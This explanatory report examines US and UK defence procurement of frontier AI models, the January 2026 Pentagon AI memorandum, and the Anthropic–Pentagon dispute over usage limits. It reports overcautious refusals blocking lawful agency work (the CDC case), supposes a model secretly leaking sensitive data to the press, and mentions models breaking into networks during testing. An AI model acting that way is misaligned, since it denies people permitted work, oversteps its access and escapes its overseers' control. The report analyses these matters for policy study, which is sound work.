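# Resilience and alignment in government–industry partnerships for defence AI

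## What governments buy from AI developers, and what can go wrong

In government–industry partnerships for defence AI, armed forces and intelligence agencies obtain AI models from private companies, adapt them to official work and keep them running. The companies build these models mainly for commercial customers. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the developer OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), says it is plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. A defence ministry therefore buys a version of an existing product, from a company that has other customers and its own views on how people should use its models.

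Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Allies such as the United Kingdom and Australia face an added difficulty because the leading developers are foreign companies.

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn the patterns of language from enormous datasets and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write software. With access to tools such as a search engine or a database, the same model can work as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Pruet and colleagues distinguish these general systems from narrow ones for image recognition or the last stages of targeting, but add that the boundary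 is blurring. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output of such models as "convincing but not always correct".

Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it or alter it. Most customers never hold them; they send requests to a data centre run by the developer or a cloud company and get answers back. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further for a particular use. Pistillo and Stix (2025) wrote *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They note that in their 2025 agreements, the Pentagon and developers foresee fine-tuning models on the department's own data.

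The developer trains a model, the supplier delivers it and the deployer uses it. Sometimes one company is both developer and supplier, but often a contractor or a cloud company supplies a model that another company developed. For example, the contractor Palantir sells the US armed forces a data-analysis platform called Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that its users now work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. OpenAI and xAI are the developers, Palantir is the supplier, and the deployer is whichever service holds the licence. One such service is the Marine Corps, whose wider access took effect on 1 October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

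### Refusals, usage policies and classified networks

Developers limit the use of their models through training and contracts. A model trained to refuse will decline to answer or act on requests it classifies as unsafe or forbidden. For instance, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, as The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A usage policy in the contract lists the uses that the supplier does not permit.

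Claude, Anthropic's model family, has both kinds of limit and a third. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce that policy by technical means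 or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

A model's training can therefore conflict with the contract. The model may refuse requests the contract allows or carry out requests the contract forbids. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, but it does not change the model's weights, so the model may still refuse some lawful requests.

AI developers can see least of how their models are used on classified networks, which governments keep apart from the public internet and reserve for people with security clearance. The US government classifies information as secret if its release could cause "serious" damage to national security, and as top secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers information up to secret, according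 to *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026), and Level 7 is above that. A model used at Level 6 or 7 has to run on machines inside the network, where the developer can't monitor it in the ordinary way.

### Uses and suppliers in late 2026

Office work accounts for the largest known group of users. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, in December 2025. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said it had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez lists personnel matters, logistics and contracting among the routine work that the models could speed up. The military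 version of ChatGPT also supports unclassified planning and policy work (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot that applies AI to document classification, a process its own memo called dysfunctional (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

User counts are a poor measure of how much work the models do. In its May 2026 release *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department wrote that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil and had cut many tasks from months to days. But in September a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours on government systems, because on GenAI.mil the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The two accounts may differ because the department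 and the official mean different things by "agent" or because access varies between offices, and neither account is based on a published measurement.

There is less public evidence for uses closer to combat. In logistics, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff working with US Transportation Command built dozens of prototype apps, some of them AI bots, during the war with Iran. In data analysis, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older military systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), mentions a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation but doesn't describe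 what the model did there. In cyber defence, OpenAI wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it works with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help defenders. For offensive cyber operations, the evidence is a permission in Anthropic's usage policy, which is weaker than an account of actual use.

The War Department has few AI suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies for networks at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office (2026) noted in a letter to the Pentagon. GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The department probably has fewer than eight companies to choose from for frontier models, since Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle chiefly sell cloud computing and Nvidia chiefly sells chips. Suppliers may also share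 data centres or hardware, which exposes them to common-cause failure, where one event disables several suppliers or models at once.

Anthropic is missing from both lists. The Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic and three other developers in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), but excluded Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

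### Two needs that can fail separately

A government that depends on these companies needs resilient supply, meaning continued access to trustworthy, up-to-date models despite disputes, outages, theft, sabotage or a supplier's exit. It also needs alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as intended, and it can have either one without the other.

The exclusion of Anthropic comes close to a pure failure of supply. The District Court found that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth credited the model with "exquisite capabilities". Within days he announced a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems on security grounds. Michael estimated that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of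 its classified work to other models by 10 September.

US law defines supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product in order to spy on, deny or disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Claude presented such a risk, in part because restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. That reasoning made doubt about alignment a ground for ending supply. A month earlier, the District Court had ruled under a different statute and found the supply-chain risk designation unlawful. Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

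A smaller incident from 2025 illustrates the opposite failure, in which an agency has access to a working model that won't do part of its job. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the District Court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome.

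### Aligned with whom

In the CDC incident, the model was arguably following its training. Anthropic had designed the commercial version's refusals for the general public, and they blocked an agency with a legitimate reason to ask. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions the model is meant to follow. Pistillo and Stix make the same point about defence. A model that follows its developer's written principles on privacy or avoiding severe harm can obstruct a government's intelligence gathering, offensive cyber work or weapons research, even if the orders it refuses are lawful. They also describe a worse possibility, in which a model treats its user's conduct as a breach of those principles and secretly passes sensitive data to the press or to company staff without clearance.

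A model that always obeys its deployer can also be dangerous. If an official tells it to compile files on citizens that the law forbids the agency to collect, the model will do it, and no clerk or analyst will get the chance to object. This is why a dispute over a phrase in an OpenAI contract document drew attention. The Intercept reported, from documents it obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon had asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the final contract does not contain the phrase.

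The request for "minimal refusal" is understandable, since a consumer model's refusals would block a good deal of lawful military work. But a refusal is one of the few things inside the system that could stop an unlawful order. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, reads the phrase as likely to mean few safeguards or none. She also objects to private corporations deciding matters of warfare that are the obligations of states.

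The law is a third standard, and it ranks above the preferences of both the developer and the deployer. Training a model directly to follow the law is hard, because lawful conduct depends on facts and authorisations the model may not have, and because lawyers disagree. Anthropic argued in the negotiations that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes. If both are right, a model can satisfy the law and its deployer and still do something its developer regards as unsafe.

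The Pentagon's AI principles do not specify whose standard a model should be aligned with. They require AI to be "reliable", which the Pentagon's testing guidebook explains as dependably doing what it is designed to do and dependably not doing undesirable things. They also require it to be "governable", so that operators can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither requirement can be applied until someone has decided what the system should do. A claim that a model is aligned therefore means little unless it specifies whether the standard is set by the developer, the deployer or the law.

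Even then, the alignment may be brittle. A system that behaves well in familiar conditions can fail after further training, in new situations or under attack. Buyers therefore need assurance, meaning evidence gathered before and during use that a system is reliable and that people can control it.

### Supply, alignment and speed

Gathering that evidence takes time, and defence departments want to move quickly. Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. To move faster, the Pentagon relies heavily on other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts that fall outside most procurement rules and are used mainly for prototypes.

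Measures that help meet one need can make another harder to meet. A second supplier protects against the loss of the first but gives testers another model to examine. Fine-tuning a model to remove unwanted refusals could bring it into service sooner, but could also change other behaviour unintentionally. A government that holds a copy of the weights is better protected against a sudden loss of access, though its copy will become outdated unless the developer keeps sending new ones.

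At its event *AI on the Battlefield*, the National Security Institute asked what frameworks could support long-term collaboration between government and industry, given developers' guardrails and the government's authority over a system once it is in use. A good framework would improve supply, alignment and speed together rather than improving one by weakening another.

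## How governments buy frontier models, and how fast

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes, a legal category that can include models already on public sale. This classification affects how soon work can start and how much evidence the department needs before it buys more.

### From prototype to production

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* sets the conditions for these agreements. A prototype can be a proof of concept, a new business process or a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A commercial chatbot therefore qualifies if the department is trying it out on military work. The project can go ahead if a "nontraditional" defence contractor does a significant part of it, if outside money covers a third of the cost, or if a senior official finds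 exceptional circumstances. "Nontraditional" refers to a company's history with the Pentagon, not its size. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI as a large business and also records nontraditional participation in its agreement.

Approval rules get stricter as the expected cost rises. If the department expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must certify in writing that the project meets the conditions and needs this kind of agreement to succeed. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find the agreement essential to critical national security objectives, and the department must give Congress's defence committees 30 days' notice. The 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million each, which put them in the lower band, so this law did not require the department to tell Congress in advance.

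The department must hold a competition wherever practicable. The winning company then builds the prototype, and officials decide whether it has succeeded. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the company can get a follow-on production contract without competing again. The procurement rule *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* also requires the contracting officer to have documents confirming that the original solicitation and agreement provided for follow-on production. The law sets no minimum standard of accuracy or safety for a successful prototype, so any measures of success have to come from the agreement. For a tool that drafts logistics reports, they might be a maximum error rate and a minimum saving in staff time.

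Even after a contract is signed, an official must review how well the system protects information and grant an authorisation to operate before the model can run on a military network. A system approved for sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5 needs another approval for secret data at Level 6. These security reviews don't establish whether the model's answers are accurate or whether its behaviour matches anyone's intentions.

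Ordinary US defence contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rules for purchases. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them about selling to the Pentagon. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its usual contracts, which tend to fix requirements at the start and impose rules that commercial customers don't. The firms preferred contracts they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on. Such contracts suit machine learning because developers often learn what a model can do only by trying it on the customer's data. Bowne finished the study in February 2023, before most of the present market for frontier models existed, so it is better evidence about AI firms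 in general than about the four companies that won the 2025 awards.

The prototype route avoids much of the paperwork. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's agreement is exempt from the government's cost accounting standards and needs no subcontracting plan. The usual procurement ethics rules still apply, and if payments exceed $5 million, the agreement normally has to let Congress's auditor examine the company's records. But that requirement doesn't apply to companies with no other recent agreement that allows government audits, and a newcomer to defence work may well have none.

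### The 2025 agreements

OpenAI received the first award in June 2025, and in July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the full group of four companies, with awards of up to $200 million each. CDAO (2025) wrote that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", but it did not specify the missions, as Albon noted. The office made the awards under its own contracting authority and presented this as proof that defence buying can move as fast as the technology.

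The ceilings are a poor guide to what the Pentagon has spent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing. More than nine months after the award, the total was still about $2 million, or 1% of the widely quoted $200 million, according to HigherGov's record, last modified on 31 March 2026. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. These figures cover only this agreement, and the Pentagon may also pay for OpenAI's models through other contracts, for example with Palantir or a cloud company.

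The companies agreed to supply expertise as well as models. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes and help anticipate how adversaries might use AI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives more detail, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Many of the documents are heavily redacted.

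Under all four agreements, the Pentagon and the companies exchange information. The companies can receive test datasets, briefings on military operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for future AI use. In return, they brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff join tabletop exercises, in which participants work through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI techniques and to run seminars on responsible AI.

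Under the contracts, the companies are also to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Pentagon has a good reason to ask for the forecasts, because developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else does. A supplier's forecast can help testers decide what to look for, but it can't replace their tests, because the supplier would lose business if it reported a serious problem.

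The relationship became closer in 2026, when an amendment dated 27 February provided for OpenAI to place its engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, said the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The wording that The Intercept quotes is narrower. It covers helping government staff install and use OpenAI's system in "warfighting support settings", but does not specify the tasks.

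The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

This amendment complicates the sequence from prototype to production, because it seems that a model can enter operational use before officials have to certify that the prototype succeeded. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks was a new version of the prototype deal, and a month later HigherGov still listed the deal as a prototype. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf accepts that some research contracts may not need testing or risk assessment. She argues that the 2025 awards do need them, because the department made the awards to address "critical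 national security challenges". The February amendment strengthens her argument, because an exemption that makes sense for a laboratory trial is hard to defend once commanders are using the model.

### Eight companies for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for secret and higher-level networks. The morning's press release named seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. A spokesperson told reporters that some companies were on contract and others were still finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon didn't announce when any of the models would be available or how much it would pay for them.

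Michael said the department deliberately chose different kinds of supplier, including developers of open-source models, developers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft. One of the eight, Reflection, is a startup backed by Nvidia. In July, Senator Warren's office asked why the department had chosen Reflection when the company had not yet publicly released a model. Warren also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and what internal tests the department uses to compare models for a particular job.

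The announcement is therefore poor evidence of how fast the Pentagon can start using a model. By September, OpenAI's and xAI's models were running in Maven, so at least two of the eight agreements had led to use. For the other companies, the public record shows an agreement in principle but no date of first use.

### The British fast lane

Britain has focused on awarding contracts faster. Since April 2026, the Ministry of Defence has sent software, AI and off-the-shelf products through a three-month fast lane. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Both figures come from *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

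The comparison favours the new lane because the older average is for large contracts in a system the ministry built to buy ships, tanks and aircraft, while the three months apply to products that are simpler to buy. Three months is also the length the ministry planned, and CSIS gives no figures for how long awards have actually taken.

CSIS credits the reforms with making procurement faster but argues that they don't deal with what is unusual about AI. The ministry still manages AI through a process designed for physical equipment. A model that passed its tests can fail six months later because the data it receives has changed or an adversary has adapted. British policy requires staff to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but the ministry has not yet turned this into contract terms. Its standard terms on intellectual property cover patents and technical documents but were not written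 with training data or model weights in mind.

The ministry is also short of people who can judge whether a model is reliable. In 2025, Parliament's Defence Committee found that AI experts had limited influence on purchasing decisions. The ministry has started a training course called "How to buy AI", which CSIS wants it to extend to all procurement staff. Until it does, awarding contracts faster mainly gives inexperienced buyers less time to ask questions. The American prototype route makes contracts easy to revise once problems appear, but it can leave the public and Congress unsure what the department has bought.

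### What the January 2026 memorandum ordered

The Department of War set its own targets for speed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memorandum from Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

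The memorandum is best known for a 30-day target. In it, Hegseth told CDAO to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment of the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported a slightly stricter rule, that the department must deploy the models within that time. Hegseth also made the 30-day target a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a developer that is slow to deliver to government networks could lose to a rival with a weaker model.

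ChatGPT's arrival on the GenAI.mil portal gives some idea of how far the department was from its target. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026, and staff could use the model from 31 August, as Vincent reported, a wait of 203 days. The comparison is indirect because the target concerns new models rather than new suppliers, and updates may go faster now that ChatGPT is on the portal. During those months, the only frontier models on the portal were Google's, however good the alternatives were.

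Hegseth also ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Anyone who refuses CDAO's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, including the department's own rules. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes "test and evaluation and certification".

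Future funding is to depend mainly on how much staff use a system and how it affects missions. Usage is much easier to measure than effects on missions. Warren complained that in May the department's only evidence of success was the number of users, prompts and agents. Project leaders whose budgets depend on usage have a reason to avoid any test that would take a tool out of service for a month.

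### Speed against safeguards

In the memorandum's most disputed sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. Elsewhere he objected to models with ideological "tuning" and to suppliers' usage policies, so he may partly have meant models that follow their developers' standards instead of the Pentagon's. Taken literally, though, the sentence also covers models that fail to do what the Pentagon wants.

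There is a good case for his judgement. No frontier model is perfectly aligned, so a department that waited for one would have no frontier models. Waiting also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a faulty system. Bowne, who wrote the thesis partly during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, observed that the speed of public procurement can decide whether people live or die. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, argues similarly that the United States must adopt AI "aggressively" to keep its military lead.

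A slow approval process doesn't necessarily leave staff with safer models, either. Hegseth wrote that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a year of review could leave staff using a less reliable model than the public can buy. Some faults also appear only in real use, so a limited early release can help testers find them. Staff with poor tools at work may also turn to better ones elsewhere, where the department can't control what they type in.

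This case is strongest for office work, where someone can correct a badly drafted report. But Hegseth applied the same judgement to all seven projects, including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and nobody can undo a mistaken strike.

Nine months before the memorandum, Khlaaf and West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that lower safety standards would weaken national security. An unreliable model can cause commanders to make tactical and strategic mistakes, and an insecure one gives adversaries a way into military systems. On this view, skipping safeguards to beat China may give China an advantage.

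Khlaaf and West also dispute that an arms race is a reason to relax standards. Their example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power is acceptable. Starr worked during the nuclear arms race and still wanted explicit limits. For nuclear power, he proposed a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept. He thought engineers should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that the companies selling AI have taken over both jobs.

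They also reject the popular shortcut of accepting an AI system if it makes no more mistakes than an average person. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so the same error rate can mean very different dangers. For instance, a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand tired analysts will make unrelated ones.

They doubted that AI worked well enough to justify the hurry, but that part of their paper is dated because models have improved a great deal since April 2025. They also say little about the risks of delay, the other half of Hegseth's comparison. But their main argument doesn't depend on models being weak. Khlaaf has since pointed to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during testing, which only capable models could have done.

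They are also right that judging whether one risk outweighs another requires an estimate of both. In the unclassified memorandum, Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and a benchmark for "model objectivity", but set no limit on how often or how badly a model may fail. A limit for each type of use would preserve most of what he wants, since office tools could be deployed quickly with light checks, while anything involved in targeting would first have to meet a much stricter standard.

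### Where the time goes

Relaxing safeguards saves time only if safeguards cause the delay. Besides testing, Hegseth's list of blockers includes authorisations to operate, data sharing, contracting and hiring, but he gave no figures for the delay each causes.

Contracting doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least for frontier models. OpenAI and the government agreed to one expanded version of their contract on 6 February 2026 and signed the next on 27 February, in a deal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". But ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August. The largest developers can now get the quick award that Bowne's firms wanted. Developers may have less room to negotiate, however, because Hegseth also ordered a standard any-lawful-use clause for all AI contracts.

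Accreditation is a more likely cause. Hegseth told officials to accept each other's authorisations quickly, which suggests that different offices had been repeating the same reviews. ChatGPT and Grok both had Level 5 approval when they arrived on the portal. The Pentagon has not published how long that review took, but if it took up most of the 203 days, faster security reviews would save more time than lighter safety testing.

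The most direct testimony comes from the official who told Vincent about doing four hours' work in 20 minutes at home. Besides the lack of agents and inbox access, the official complained that GenAI.mil had no application programming interface, which would let other software send requests to the model. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports Hegseth's complaint in a January speech that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate programs and databases. If a model can't reach the data, someone has to copy and paste it in.

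The official's comparison is one person's estimate, and it covers different models as well as different systems. But it is consistent with the Pentagon's description of ChatGPT's military version, which launched with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features to follow "over time". Some connections may be missing as a deliberate security precaution, because an agent with access to an inbox can read sensitive messages and send mistaken ones.

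Computing capacity probably matters more on classified networks, where a model can't use spare capacity on the public internet. Hegseth promised substantial investment in computing, and the War Department wrote in May that the eight companies would provide resources for deployment at Levels 6 and 7. Neither document mentions a model delayed by a computing shortage.

Safety testing is the alleged cause of delay with the least evidence behind it. Hegseth called testing a blocker but gave no example of a model it had delayed. In July, Warren wrote that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details about its testing.

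Staff also need time to learn about a new system, and launching it in a hurry can waste some of the time saved. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers without warning. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that at least one senior army official's office wondered whether it was a cyberattack until staff saw a memo and videos from Hegseth.

The department could settle much of this by publishing the dates of each unclassified model's public release, contract, end of testing, authorisation and first use. Congress could then see whether the Barrier Removal Board was removing the barriers that cause most of the delay or just those that are easiest to waive.

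## Who sets the limits on military use

Hegseth's order to put a clause permitting any lawful use in every AI contract was about control rather than speed. Anthropic refused to accept the clause for two uses. By October the Pentagon had excluded the company, which had won one lawsuit over the exclusion and lost another.

### Usage policies, any-lawful-use clauses and statutes

Suppose an intelligence analyst buys phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to identify everyone who attended a protest. A usage policy like Anthropic's forbids this if it amounts to mass surveillance. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the analyst can go ahead if the agency's lawyers conclude that data anyone can buy needs no warrant. If Congress passed a statute requiring a warrant, the request would be illegal without one, whichever company's model the analyst used.

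| | Who decides | Who can check | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The supplier, if the customer accepts its terms | Mainly the deployer, since the supplier can't see classified use | The supplier can object, sue or stop supplying |
| Any-lawful-use clause | The government's lawyers, unless a court disagrees | Inspectors general, congressional committees and sometimes courts | The supplier has little to complain about unless the use was illegal |
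| Statute | Congress | Inspectors general, congressional committees and sometimes courts | A court can stop the practice, and some laws allow prosecution |

Anthropic had less power to enforce its usage policy than the dispute over it might suggest. Claude reached the Pentagon largely through partner companies, which had agreed to the policy. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone reported it. It could then have complained to the partner, gone to court or declined to supply the next model, but none of these would have stopped an operation already under way.

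An any-lawful-use clause adds no limits beyond those in existing law. No US statute bans weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is a departmental rule that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive.

The law on surveillance is stricter but has gaps. The Constitution and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict the interception of Americans' communications but place far fewer limits on the use of information that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to use it. An AI model could go through all of such a dataset, rather than the small part that a few analysts could examine.

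A statute applies to every supplier, so it stays in force when the Pentagon replaces one. But it is hard to enforce in court when the government acts in secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who brought it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A person secretly profiled by an agency using a model would face the same difficulty.

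### The talks, from autumn 2025 to February 2026

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the new GenAI.mil portal, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, both of which had applied to its Pentagon work from the start.

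Michael then exchanged emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders offered at a meeting on 4 December to let the Pentagon call the company in real time and ask for an exception to the prohibitions. Michael later cited this offer as evidence that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

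Amodei set out Anthropic's proposed limits in an email on 15 January. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon on military operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. According to news reports, Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

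Around this time an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software vendor on the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Michael, the executive questioned whether the use was proper. The District Court could not tell from the government's records whether the executive had doubted the model's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

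On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many of the department's other vendors had never raised them. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

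### The exclusion orders

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

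A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration, which runs an AI portal for the rest of government, immediately suspended Anthropic's models. The State Department, the Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator also cut ties with the company. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude.

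The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. On 2 March Michael signed a four-page memo that gave the government's whole rationale. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

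### The case for government control

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials who answer to voters should make the decisions in war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a military operation, but neither can dismiss the board of an AI company. If a vendor may decide which lawful operations its software supports, it has a share of power that nobody elected it to hold. In an April statement reported by MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

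Contract limits can also cause practical trouble, since "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" both need interpretation. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because there is too little time. A navy lawyer and a company lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether a ban on autonomous warfare covers an AI model that helps run such a system. A commander who needs an answer in seconds has no time to ask the company for an exception. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted this concern, finding that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

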